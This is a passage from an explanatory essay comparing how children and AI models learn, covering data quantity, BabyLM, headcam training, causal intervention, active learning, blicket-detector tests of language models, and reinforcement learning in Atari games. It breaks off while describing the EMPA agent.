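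A small head start can nevertheless save a lot of data. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths trained a network on many small artificial languages so that its starting weights favoured the kinds of pattern those languages had in common. The network could then learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, which ordinary networks cannot do. When it went on to learn English from text written or spoken for children, it had only a slight advantage over a network with random starting weights. The experiment shows that a prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as the evolutionary explanation requires, but nobody knows which prior would do this for a whole human language.

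### Counting what children see

Children also receive much more than words. Yann LeCun, one of Dupoux's co-authors, has made this point with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Fifteen trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received nearly twice as much data as the model.

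The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor unit here. One moment of vision is almost the same as the next, and an hour of looking at a floor provides very little information about grammar, whereas people write text to communicate. Children who are blind from birth provide a more direct test. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed several of them in the 1980s and found that, after a slightly slow start, their language developed much like that of sighted children. One blind girl used "look" and "see" sensibly, taking "look" to mean exploring with her hands when it applied to her. If the optic nerve's 10¹⁴ bytes made up for the missing text, these children should have had severe trouble with language.

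Vision surely helps sighted children learn what words refer to, and it teaches them much that has nothing to do with words. The psychologist Caroline Rowland emphasises coordination between the senses rather than the quantity of data. According to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, she argues that sight, sound and touch give a child synchronised cues, and that exploring keeps creating new ones. This explanation is more plausible than one based on how many bytes a child takes in, but it is harder to test.

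### Learning from people who are present

In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu exposed nine-month-old American infants to Mandarin in 12 sessions of 25 minutes, about five hours in all. Some infants played with a Mandarin speaker in the room, while others watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers. Afterwards, the first group could distinguish two Mandarin consonants about as well as infants in Taiwan. The infants who were given only recordings did no better than infants who had heard only English. Exposure alone did not teach them this distinction, although it was enough for learning Saffran's artificial words.

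A live person may show infants what to attend to. Dolan (2026), in *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains*, describes a study of infants in Britain and Singapore in which eye contact seemed to help them select which words to learn, possibly by synchronizing their brain activity with the speaker's. A language model has no such filter during pretraining, when every token contributes to the loss.

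However, children do not seem to need much speech of their own. Marisa Casillas and colleagues reported in 2020 that children in a Tseltal Mayan village hear less than four minutes of speech an hour addressed to them, yet start to say words and combine them at about the usual ages. Frank's lower estimate raises the same problem for any explanation based on input, because children who hear a tenth as many words as others still learn to talk and can still pick up the rules of a new board game. (Children also choose part of their own data by acting, which is a separate advantage.)

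### BabyLM: other ways to learn from the same words

Researchers can find out how much depends on the method of learning by fixing the data and varying everything else. BabyLM, a yearly competition since 2023, does this by limiting entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. More than half of the original collection was transcribed speech, some of it addressed to children, and the rest included children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

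One of the main tests presents two nearly identical sentences, such as "Many dogs bark" and "Many dogs barks", and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. In 2023 a team from the University of Oslo won both tracks with a network in which each layer could draw on all the earlier ones. It scored about 85% when trained on 100 million words and about 80% when trained on 10 million. Llama 2, a model from Meta, scored about 84% after training on 2 trillion tokens, so on this test a better method made up for a 20,000-fold difference in data.

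Copying childhood more closely has worked less well. Many entrants in 2023 gave their models easy sentences before hard ones, and most gained little or nothing. In 2024 no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, which is another reason to doubt that adding senses alone would close the gap. The winner that year, again from Oslo, learned to predict both hidden words and next words. It was good at grammar, but it scored only about 58% on questions about everyday facts, such as physical and social relations, where guessing would give 50%.

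The early winners also used a lot of computation to learn from so little data. They went through the same text hundreds of times, whereas a child never hears a whole year of speech repeated. In 2024, results improved steadily with computation, so the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text in 2025. They also added a track in which models could learn from a larger model's feedback. Some 2025 entries still beat the best methods of earlier years, and new architectures and objectives again did best.

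These results make Frank's "nonsense generator" seem too harsh a description of the models' grammar. They support him on nearly everything else, because none of these models can hold a conversation or follow a new game as a five-year-old can. Frank also warned that even the best architecture might fail without coherent talk about the here and now. He notes that small models become surprisingly competent when they learn from simple stories, but a larger language model generated those stories, so the trillions of tokens it was trained on should be counted too.

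### Training on one child's experience

Researchers can also give a model what a particular child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head from the age of 6 months to 25 months. They had 61 hours of usable footage, about 1% of the time he was awake, which gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their network converts a frame v and an utterance u into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are, s(v, u). Training then reduces a loss that, for each frame, is essentially

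$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(v_i,\,u_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(v_i,\,u_j)}}$$

The loss is small when a frame is more similar to the utterance that accompanied it than to other utterances. The infants in Smith and Yu's study made a similar comparison across scenes with six words, but here the scenes are real and the words often refer to something out of view.

In the test, the network was given a word and had to pick which of four frames from Sam's world showed the object. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that had learned from 400 million captioned pictures on the web did only about five points better. When the researchers shuffled which frames went with which utterances, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned from which frames and utterances occurred together. With pictures of unfamiliar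 objects on a plain background, it was right about 35% of the time. It confused "hand" with "sand" because most of the frames that went with "hand" were from the beach. Language Hat's *AI language learning whee* cites the observation that it looked at the wrong part of the picture for "cat".

Unlike Sam, the network received speech that people had already transcribed into separate words, and the main test covered just 22 words. Sam might also have been an unusually easy case, so in 2025 Vong and Lake extended the method to all three children in the same collection, using more than 500 hours of video and automatic transcripts. Networks learned words from each child's recordings, though not equally well. The experiments show that simple associations could get a child started on concrete nouns, but not whether children actually learn them that way.

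A group at Princeton has since used far more data, without a transcriber's help with word boundaries. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day and collected about 1.18 million hours of audio and video. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) then trained a separate model for each of eight of these infants on the 6 to 27 million words spoken in that child's home. The model first learns to divide sound into units of 20 milliseconds, then learns to predict the next unit, and adds a sequence to its dictionary once the sequence becomes reliably predictable. It receives each day's speech in the original order. At the end of the day it also replays some speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, to imitate what memory does during sleep.

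The models learned thousands of words, at much the same pace as the children. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N+1* that models learned far fewer words when they were given only part of a child's recordings or trained without the nightly replay.

This study extends Saffran's experiment to the amount of speech a child hears, and it is the best evidence so far that a learner can find words in that much speech by prediction. The match with children is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. The models were counted as knowing a word if they could predict its sound, while the children were counted as knowing a word if their parents reported that they understood or said it. The team also gave the models a computer voice reading the transcripts, instead of the original home recordings, to remove noise and echo.

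Noise seems to matter a good deal. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) reviews experiments by Marvin Lavechin and colleagues, who trained a similar kind of network on real recordings from French and English homes. Networks trained on audiobooks get better at telling apart the sounds of the language they have heard, as infants do. Those trained on the home recordings did not show the same advantage, but they gained part of it when the researchers built in some biases about how to process speech.

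### How much has to be built in

Since at least Plato's *Meno*, nativists have argued, without relying on experiments, that people know too much for any process of learning to explain, so some of their knowledge must have been there all along. Networks that start with random weights and end up writing fluent prose are a counterexample. Rothschild argues that they vindicate part of associationism, the old theory that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations, because one gradual, error-driven procedure works for vision, language and games. Brains and language models may also develop along a similar path. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues compared brain recordings from people of different ages with language models at different stages of training, and found that some representations appear only in older brains and only in models with more training.

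The same learning procedure can operate on top of innate structure, so Rothschild does not conclude that infants are blank slates. Many successful networks also have a lot of built-in structure. Convolutional networks, for example, process every small patch of an image in the same way, a constraint that engineers borrowed from the visual system of mammals. In 2020, networks without this constraint did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million labelled images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. Structure and data can therefore substitute for each other, and a learner with little data needs more structure.

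This is why the data gap supports the other side. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the university, contrasts machines that "start very dumb and become very smart" with people, who he thinks are intelligent from the start. A model that needs trillions of tokens does not refute him, because no child learns from that much data. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore urge psychologists to use models trained on a human-scale amount of data.

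On that scale, the answer so far depends on what the learner has to learn. Networks with no built-in grammar can get most of the way to matching human judgements of grammar with 100 million words, so the associationist reading is strongest for grammar, the area where nativists used to be most confident. But built-in biases help with real, noisy speech. This fits a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and colleagues, which Rothschild discusses, that evolution mainly shaped perception, attention and motivation and left the central learning mechanisms general.

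Knowledge of objects is the hardest case to classify as innate or learned. Infants a few months old look longer when a solid thing seems to pass through another, which Spelke takes as a sign of core knowledge. But in 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos, and it became good at telling possible events from impossible ones. Even versions trained on only about a week of unique footage did better than chance. A three-month-old has been awake for longer than that, so her surprise could in principle come from watching, unlike the behavior of the newly hatched chicks, which had not watched anything.

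## Interaction: what acting teaches that watching does not

A network that learns from video cannot act on what it sees. A three-month-old can hardly do so either, but before her first birthday she will pull cloths off hidden toys and repeatedly drop spoons from her high chair. Dupoux and colleagues name two weaknesses of systems that only observe: they struggle to tell causes from correlations, and they cannot choose which data to get next. A learner that acts can overcome both. It also learns how its own movements change what it sees, which matters for anything with a body. People often use "interaction" for all three benefits, but each rests on different evidence, and a learner can get some of them from other people's actions.

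### Observation and intervention

Suppose that there are two lamps, X and Y, in a house across the street. Every evening somebody inside tosses a coin, turns both lamps on if it lands heads and leaves both off if it lands tails. A neighbour who cannot see the coin finds both lamps lit on about half the evenings and both dark on the rest. If 1 stands for a lit lamp, she can predict Y perfectly from X. But if she walks over one evening and switches X on herself, Y still depends on the coin:

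$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1 \qquad\quad P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation for an intervention, which means setting a variable oneself instead of watching it take its value. By working the switch, the neighbour breaks the usual connection between the coin and lamp X, so any remaining connection between X and Y must run from X to Y, and in this case there is none.

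A second house has no coin. Its lamp X comes on at random, and a wire from X turns on Y. From across the street the two houses look the same. The neighbour could not tell them apart by watching for another thousand evenings, but could by switching X on. If Y stays dark even once, there is no wire. If Y lights up five times in a row, the odds in favour of the wire rise by a factor of 32, because the coin would produce that result only one time in 32.

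Observation can be enough when the learner already knows a lot. Astronomers explained the tides without moving the Moon, because they had a theory of gravity. The neighbour learns just as much from seeing a visitor use the switch as from using it herself, provided she knows that the visitor had not looked at the coin first.

### Preschoolers and the two-lever box

The psychologist Jean Piaget believed that children build their knowledge of causes by acting on things. Later researchers found that even older children design poor experiments, typically by changing several things at once. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, asked whether free play might still give children the evidence they need.

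An adult showed 64 preschoolers, with an average age of four years and nine months, a red box with two levers. A toy duck and a straw puppet could pop up from the middle. For 16 of the children, the adult and the child always pressed their levers at the same moment, and both toys always appeared together. This evidence is confounded because either lever might control either toy, or both. The other 48 children, in three groups, also saw each lever work separately. The adult then put a new yellow box next to the red one and left the child to play for a minute.

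Children normally prefer a new toy. Two of the three groups that knew how the red box worked played longer with the new yellow one, and the third divided its time evenly. The children with confounded evidence played longer with the red box, and 12 of the 16 pressed each lever separately at some point, which would show what each lever did.

That last figure is less striking because between 31% and 50% of the children in the other groups also pressed the levers separately, although they had nothing left to find out and spent less time with the red box. Some of the 12 may simply have pressed levers until they had tried everything. Many of the children were science museum visitors, and the experiment did not check whether they learned which lever did what. Schulz and Bonawitz point to a related study with a gear toy, in which preschoolers did draw correct conclusions from evidence they had produced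 in play. The better-supported finding is that children choose to explore where something remains unexplained, which would give them useful evidence even if they had no plan for getting it.

### Choosing which examples to see

Acting can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs, even when the question is not about causes. Suppose a dog toy squeaks only when squeezed hard enough, with strength measured from 0 to 1. A passive learner observes squeezes of random strength and can tell only that the threshold lies between the strongest silent squeeze and the weakest one that produced a squeak. After n squeezes this gap averages about 2/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 squeezes to locate the threshold within 0.001.

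An active learner tries 0.5 first. If the toy is silent, the threshold must be higher, so it tries 0.75, and so on. Each squeeze halves the remaining range, and because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten are enough. In general, to get within a distance ε of the threshold,

$$n_{\text{passive}} \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\quad n_{\text{active}} \sim \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this threshold problem as its standard illustration, and *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an exact count: log₂(m) + 1 well-chosen questions do the work of m labelled examples. A million labels thus shrink to about 21. (A teacher who already knew the threshold could do better still, with one example just below it and one just above.)

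Engineers call this active learning, which normally means that a program selects which existing examples people should label. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but it provides no causal information because the program changes nothing in the world.

The advantage is also easily lost. One wrong answer at the start sends the search into the wrong half for good, and *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that simple halving works badly with even a little noise. Better methods ask again near the boundary, which recovers some of the saving. How much a learner saves by choosing its questions depends on the problem too. Suppose the toy squeaks only within a band of strengths 0.001 wide. Almost every question gets the answer "silent", which rules out very little, so the learner needs about 1,000 tries to hit the band, whether or not it chooses them. Once it has a single squeak, two short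 searches will find the edges. Rules that depend on two or more features can cause the same trouble. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) distinguishes classes of rules for which the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε from those for which it grows, in the worst case, as fast as for a passive learner. The exponential saving usually disappears if none of the rules the learner is considering is exactly right.

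### How much choosing helps people

People also benefit from choosing their own examples. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues gave people a noisy version of the threshold problem and found that choosing improved on passive learning, but by much less than machine methods achieve.

*Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) lists several possible sources of the human benefit: people can concentrate on what they don't yet know, they can uncover information that watching would never reveal, and they may remember material better when they control it. A good experiment therefore has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of choosing it. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) did this with three groups of people, who learned to sort pictures of antennas by the channel each antenna received. The antennas varied in size and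 angle. One group designed its own antennas and then saw the channel for each. Another group saw random antennas. In the third, "yoked" group, each person saw exactly the sequence of antennas that someone in the first group had designed.

When the channel depended on one feature, such as size, people who designed their own antennas did better than those who saw random ones, by a little under half a standard deviation. MacDonald and Frank repeated this comparison with 52 people online in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* and found a larger advantage, about 0.73 standard deviations. In their follow-up, yoked learners, who saw the antennas that other participants had designed, did worse than those participants despite having identical data.

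Markant and Gureckis explain this by the fit between an example and a learner's current guess. A learner who suspects that the cut-off is at medium size will test a medium antenna and learn a lot from the answer. A yoked partner who is wondering about the angle learns much less from the same picture. A competing explanation is that choosing keeps people attentive. If so, choosing should help with every kind of rule, but in the original experiment it didn't help when the channel depended on size and angle together. MacDonald and Frank later did find a benefit for such rules, which weakens this argument against the competing explanation.

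Choosing useful examples depends on already considering the right kind of rule. Markant (2016), in *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*, let all 112 participants choose their own examples and varied only the shapes. With dials, whose size and angle seem unrelated, people were 94% accurate on rules about one feature but 71% accurate on rules that combined both. With rectangles, whose height and width are easy to compare, they were 81% accurate on rules about one feature and 88% accurate on rules that combined both. A learner who never thinks of combining two features will not choose the examples that would suggest it. Watching first can help. In MacDonald and Frank's second experiment, people who watched and then chose improved more, and chose better examples, than people who chose and then watched. Infants also get experience in this more useful order, since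 they watch for months before they can do much else.

The Lancaster University account of Caroline Rowland's work describes children crawling towards new toys and pointing at what interests them. Pointing often gets a child the name of the thing she is looking at, so it is a way of requesting a label and probably reduces the data she needs. But the drop from 1,000 examples to ten requires clean answers and a simple boundary, and learning a language provides neither. Given the modest gains in the experiments above, choosing what to learn about is unlikely to explain on its own why models read hundreds of thousands of times as many words as children hear.

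### The kitten carousel

The best-known experiment on acting and watching tested how kittens learn to guide their movements by sight. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and gave them light only inside a small striped drum, for three hours a day. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness. A system of bars carried the other in a basket, so that it moved whenever its partner did and saw much the same stripes. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones went to either side about equally often.

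Held proposed that an animal has to match its own movement commands to the changes in what it sees. When a kitten takes a step, the floor comes closer by a certain amount, and after enough steps the kitten can judge distance by sight. The kitten in the basket saw nearly the same view, but its own steps did not produce the changes. Held had found something similar in adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They corrected their aim after moving their own arm, but not after an experimenter had moved it for them.

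In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague addressed the objection that the passive kittens might have been dull, frightened or damaged by the dark. They covered each kitten's eyes in turn, so that one eye was open while the animal walked and the other while it was carried. The same kitten later judged depth correctly with the first eye and failed with the second. A general defect could not produce this difference between the eyes, although poor attention while being carried could.

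Richard Walk and colleagues tested the role of attention directly in 1988. They also kept kittens from walking, but gave some of them toy cars to watch racing around a track. These kittens learned to avoid the deep side, while others that had similar light but nothing interesting to look at did not. The prism results were also inconsistent. Several laboratories found just as much adaptation when an experimenter moved the arm, and a few found it with no movement at all. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps because it provides certain information, but that it is not strictly necessary. The carousel experiment is therefore good evidence that acting is a reliable way to learn how one's own movements and sensations go together, but it does little to support the common claim that perception requires action.

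The case for acting is much stronger for skilled movement. Dupoux and colleagues note that infants learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling rather than by imitating adults. Each child has to learn to control a unique body that keeps growing. A robot has to be calibrated too, but engineers can copy its calibration to every other robot of the same design, at least until the joints wear.

### Can a system that only reads learn about causes?

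Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: seeing that things go together, knowing what would happen if one did something, and knowing what would have happened if one had acted differently. In general, data from one level cannot answer questions on the next, however much of it there is, as the example of the two houses shows. In 2018 Pearl concluded that a system that fits any objective to observed data, no matter how clever, cannot get beyond the lowest level. A language model pretrained on text looks like such a system, and many people have inferred that these models can only repeat causal statements they have read.

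Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, that passive data need not be observational. An experiment's results are still causal evidence for somebody who reads about them instead of carrying it out. A million diary entries recording that both lamps were lit would not answer the neighbour's question, but a single entry saying that a guest had switched on X and Y had stayed dark would. The web contains many reports of such interventions, from clinical trials to accounts of how somebody fixed a printer.

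They also showed that a passive learner can learn the method of experimenting as well as its results. Their agent faced five variables, A to E, whose effects on one another changed each time. It had five steps in which to set variables and see what changed, and then had to make one of them, say E, as large as possible. During training it took no actions, but learned to predict the moves of an expert that set each variable in turn and then used what it had found. The researchers excluded every case in which D influenced E, even indirectly, from the training data.

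In the test, the agent acted for the first time, and D was now a main influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, including ones based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, it also experimented on the right five when a cue marked a combination it had never seen anyone test.

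The team then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. In a game described in words, either colour, shape or texture determined which object won a reward, and the player could alter an object to find out which property counted. The model saw four worked examples involving only two of the properties. It could then find out that the third property counted, but only if the examples came with explanations or written reasoning.

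These results are consistent with Pearl's mathematics, because the agent still had to intervene in the test, and in a follow-up Lampinen and colleagues found that watching instead was not enough. The experiments also used small, tidy systems with few possible actions, and an expert had demonstrated good practice thousands of times. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust strategies. But their work does refute the inference that a model cannot investigate causes because it was trained on passive data. That inference matters less now, because developers also train models by reinforcement learning in sandboxes, where a model runs a command and gets the result.

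### Language models as experimenters

Since 2000, psychologists have studied causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Any one of these objects is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires them together. After watching the same demonstrations, preschoolers accept an AND rule more readily than adults, who tend to assume OR.

Early AI systems did badly on such tasks. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning agents tested in 2022 could learn the arrangements they had trained on but could not handle new ones, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causes from a description of the evidence. By 2025, agents built on language models could do the task but shared the adult preference for OR.

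In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and models run their own tests on four objects, two of which worked to light a machine. With 16 possible sets of working objects and two possible rules, there were 32 hypotheses. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number remaining, so even an ideal experimenter needs about five tests. AND rules, which require objects to be combined, take longer in practice. If object A lights the machine alone, its role is clear at once, but if A and B light it together, the learner still has to try each separately.

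The 306 adults fell into three equal groups. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects. Among yoked observers, who watched somebody else's tests, the figure was 45%. The remaining group proposed tests but received the results of another person's, and only 12% were right, when picking a set at random would succeed 6% of the time. Thinking up experiments is evidently of little use without seeing how they turn out. (Getting answers to questions one did not ask may also have confused people, which would make them look worse than ordinary observers.)

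The table shows how often people and models that ran their own tests got both the objects and the rule right.

| Learner | OR rule | AND rule | Average tests in successful AND trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
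| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues stress that the models still lag behind the top human explorers on AND rules. But they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have been more accurate. Those six people did use fewer tests than GPT-5, averaging 8.5. GPT-5 was right more often than the average adult and needed slightly fewer tests. The model results are less solid than they look, because the 24 trials repeat six arrangements four times each. However, all six models date from 2025, so the table probably understates what current ones can do. The study did not test children, so it does not show whether any model explores with a four-year-old's openness to unusual rules.

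This environment is also very small, with only four objects and a light. The model is told what it can do and what it has to find out, whereas a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games gets no explanation and has to discover both.

### When somebody else's experiment is enough

When two causal explanations fit everything anyone has observed, as with the lamps, someone has to intervene to tell them apart. The learner has to do it only if nobody else has done so and left a record. Other people have already done this for much of what adults know about causes. Hardly anyone has personally tested whether penicillin kills bacteria, for example. A language model can learn from such records much as a student in a library does. But neither has a record to consult when a program that a colleague wrote this morning crashes for no visible reason. To find the fault, they may have to change one line at a time and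 run the program again.

The other two benefits mainly make learning more efficient. A large enough random sample will include the examples that an active learner would have chosen, so choosing them reduces the amount of data needed, sometimes enormously and sometimes not at all. Kittens can apparently learn to see depth without walking if they pay attention, though they learn more reliably by walking. Motor skill is the exception, because a child can't learn how hard to push with her own legs by watching.

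The ability to act distinguishes people from machines less than it did when language models could only continue text. A model with a sandbox can experiment, and some models already do so competently when the task is small and clearly described. Children, however, experiment without being given a task. For example, they go back to a box with two levers because they have not yet seen which one moves the duck.

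## Trial and error: people and reinforcement learning agents on new tasks

Reinforcement learning is the machine method that looks most like human learning. Agents try something, see what happens and change what they do next, as the preschoolers did with the two-lever box. Researchers can compare people and agents directly by giving both a video game they have never seen before. In the first comparisons, people learned in minutes what took agents hundreds of hours. Later agents narrowed the gap in several ways, including by starting with knowledge from text.

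### Reward prediction errors and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning, the method that trains a chess program on its own later estimates, keeps a running estimate V(s) of the total reward to expect from situation s onwards. Each step brings a reward r and a new situation s′, and the learner then computes how far off its estimate was:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

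Here δ is the reward prediction error, γ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. After a few trials, its estimate for the light is 0.4. Let the learning rate α be 0.5, and ignore discounting. Nothing more follows the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. On the next trial, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, because the monkey expects nothing before it comes on, and the juice produces an error of only 0.3. With enough trials, the error at the light approaches 1 and the error at the juice approaches 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

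*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys fit this pattern. Before training, most of these cells fired in a short burst just after the monkey got juice. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. The formula also explains why a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

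Newer results complicate this account. Models of this kind usually assume that pairing a cue with a reward more often in the same period produces more learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice sugar water after a tone, either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn the association and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many pairings in the second group. Burke and his colleagues favour a model in which a reward triggers a backward search for what came before it. The dispute continues, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* challenges one of the main experiments supporting forward prediction.

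Human choices can also resemble reinforcement learning without coming from it. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who had to learn which of three responses went with each picture. People avoided repeating their mistakes when there were only a few pictures, but with six, their wrong choices hardly depended on their earlier mistakes. The model that fitted best combined a short-lived memory of recent outcomes with a habit of repeating earlier responses, right or wrong. Neither part could learn the task properly from rewards alone, but the memory produced good responses often enough for useful habits to form. The dopamine recordings are therefore good evidence that brains compute something like a prediction error, but weak evidence that a person learning a new game uses the same algorithm as an Atari agent.

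### Learning with and without a model

A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought. A model-based learner also learns what each action tends to lead to, and uses this knowledge to plan. *The choice-wide behavioral association study* explains the difference with a laboratory game. A player chooses one of two pictures. Picture 1 usually leads to a second choice from set A, and picture 2 usually leads to set B. Suppose the player chooses picture 2, which on this rare occasion leads to set A, and wins a prize there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose picture 2 again, because a prize followed it. A model-based learner switches to picture 1, which is more likely to lead back to set A.

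A model is most useful when the goal changes. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues conjectured that a good player of the Atari game Frostbite could pursue a new goal with little or no practice. A model-free agent would have to relearn which actions lead to reward.

### Minutes against hundreds of hours

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind trained a model-free network called DQN on 49 Atari games. It received only the screen and the score, and it played more than half of the games at roughly the level of a professional games tester.

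In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly people learn such games. They gave newcomers at least 15 minutes on one of four games and compared their scores with those of DDQN, an improved DQN, after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. In every game, people passed the agent's 115-hour score within a few minutes. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat its 920-hour score. The four games are little evidence of who plays better in the end, because the researchers deliberately chose two at which the fully trained agent beats people and two at which it loses. The agent also had to learn to see, while people started with a working visual system.

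People also learned from sources that the agent could not use. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Newcomers scored 356 points on average in their first game. Those who first watched someone else play for 86 seconds scored 1,144, and those who first read the instruction manual scored 1,848. Without such help, players needed about five minutes of play to reach roughly 1,000 points.

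### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by changing how a game looked, or sometimes how its controls worked, while keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

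| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing ladders takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space has textures, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
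| Decoy blocks surround the plain blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Familiar physics mattered less. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time only to about three minutes. In the hardest version, gravity and the controls worked normally, but people moved almost at random, and many gave up even though the researchers had more than doubled the pay.

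The most useful knowledge was quite general. Knowing that keys open doors helped less than knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the 2017 study, the birds and fish in Frostbite were still obviously objects after they were blurred, which may be why the blurring made no significant difference to beginners' scores.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game of the same type. People finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 key presses and a disguised version in 6,500. The agent needed about 4 million for either, which MIT Technology Review (2018) converted to 37 hours of continuous play. The only disguise that slowed the agent much was the one that made similar objects look different. It then needed nearly twice as many actions, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in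 assumption that similar objects look similar.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### An agent that builds theories

If knowledge about objects and causes helps people learn quickly, giving a machine that knowledge should help it learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an agent called EMPA. EMPA represents a game as a short program that lists the kinds of object, what happens when two of them touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 10³⁷ such programs. After every step, EMPA gives more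 weight to the programs that explain what it has seen. It explores by bringing together objects it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating the game with the most probable program.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games made of coloured blocks. They defined learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

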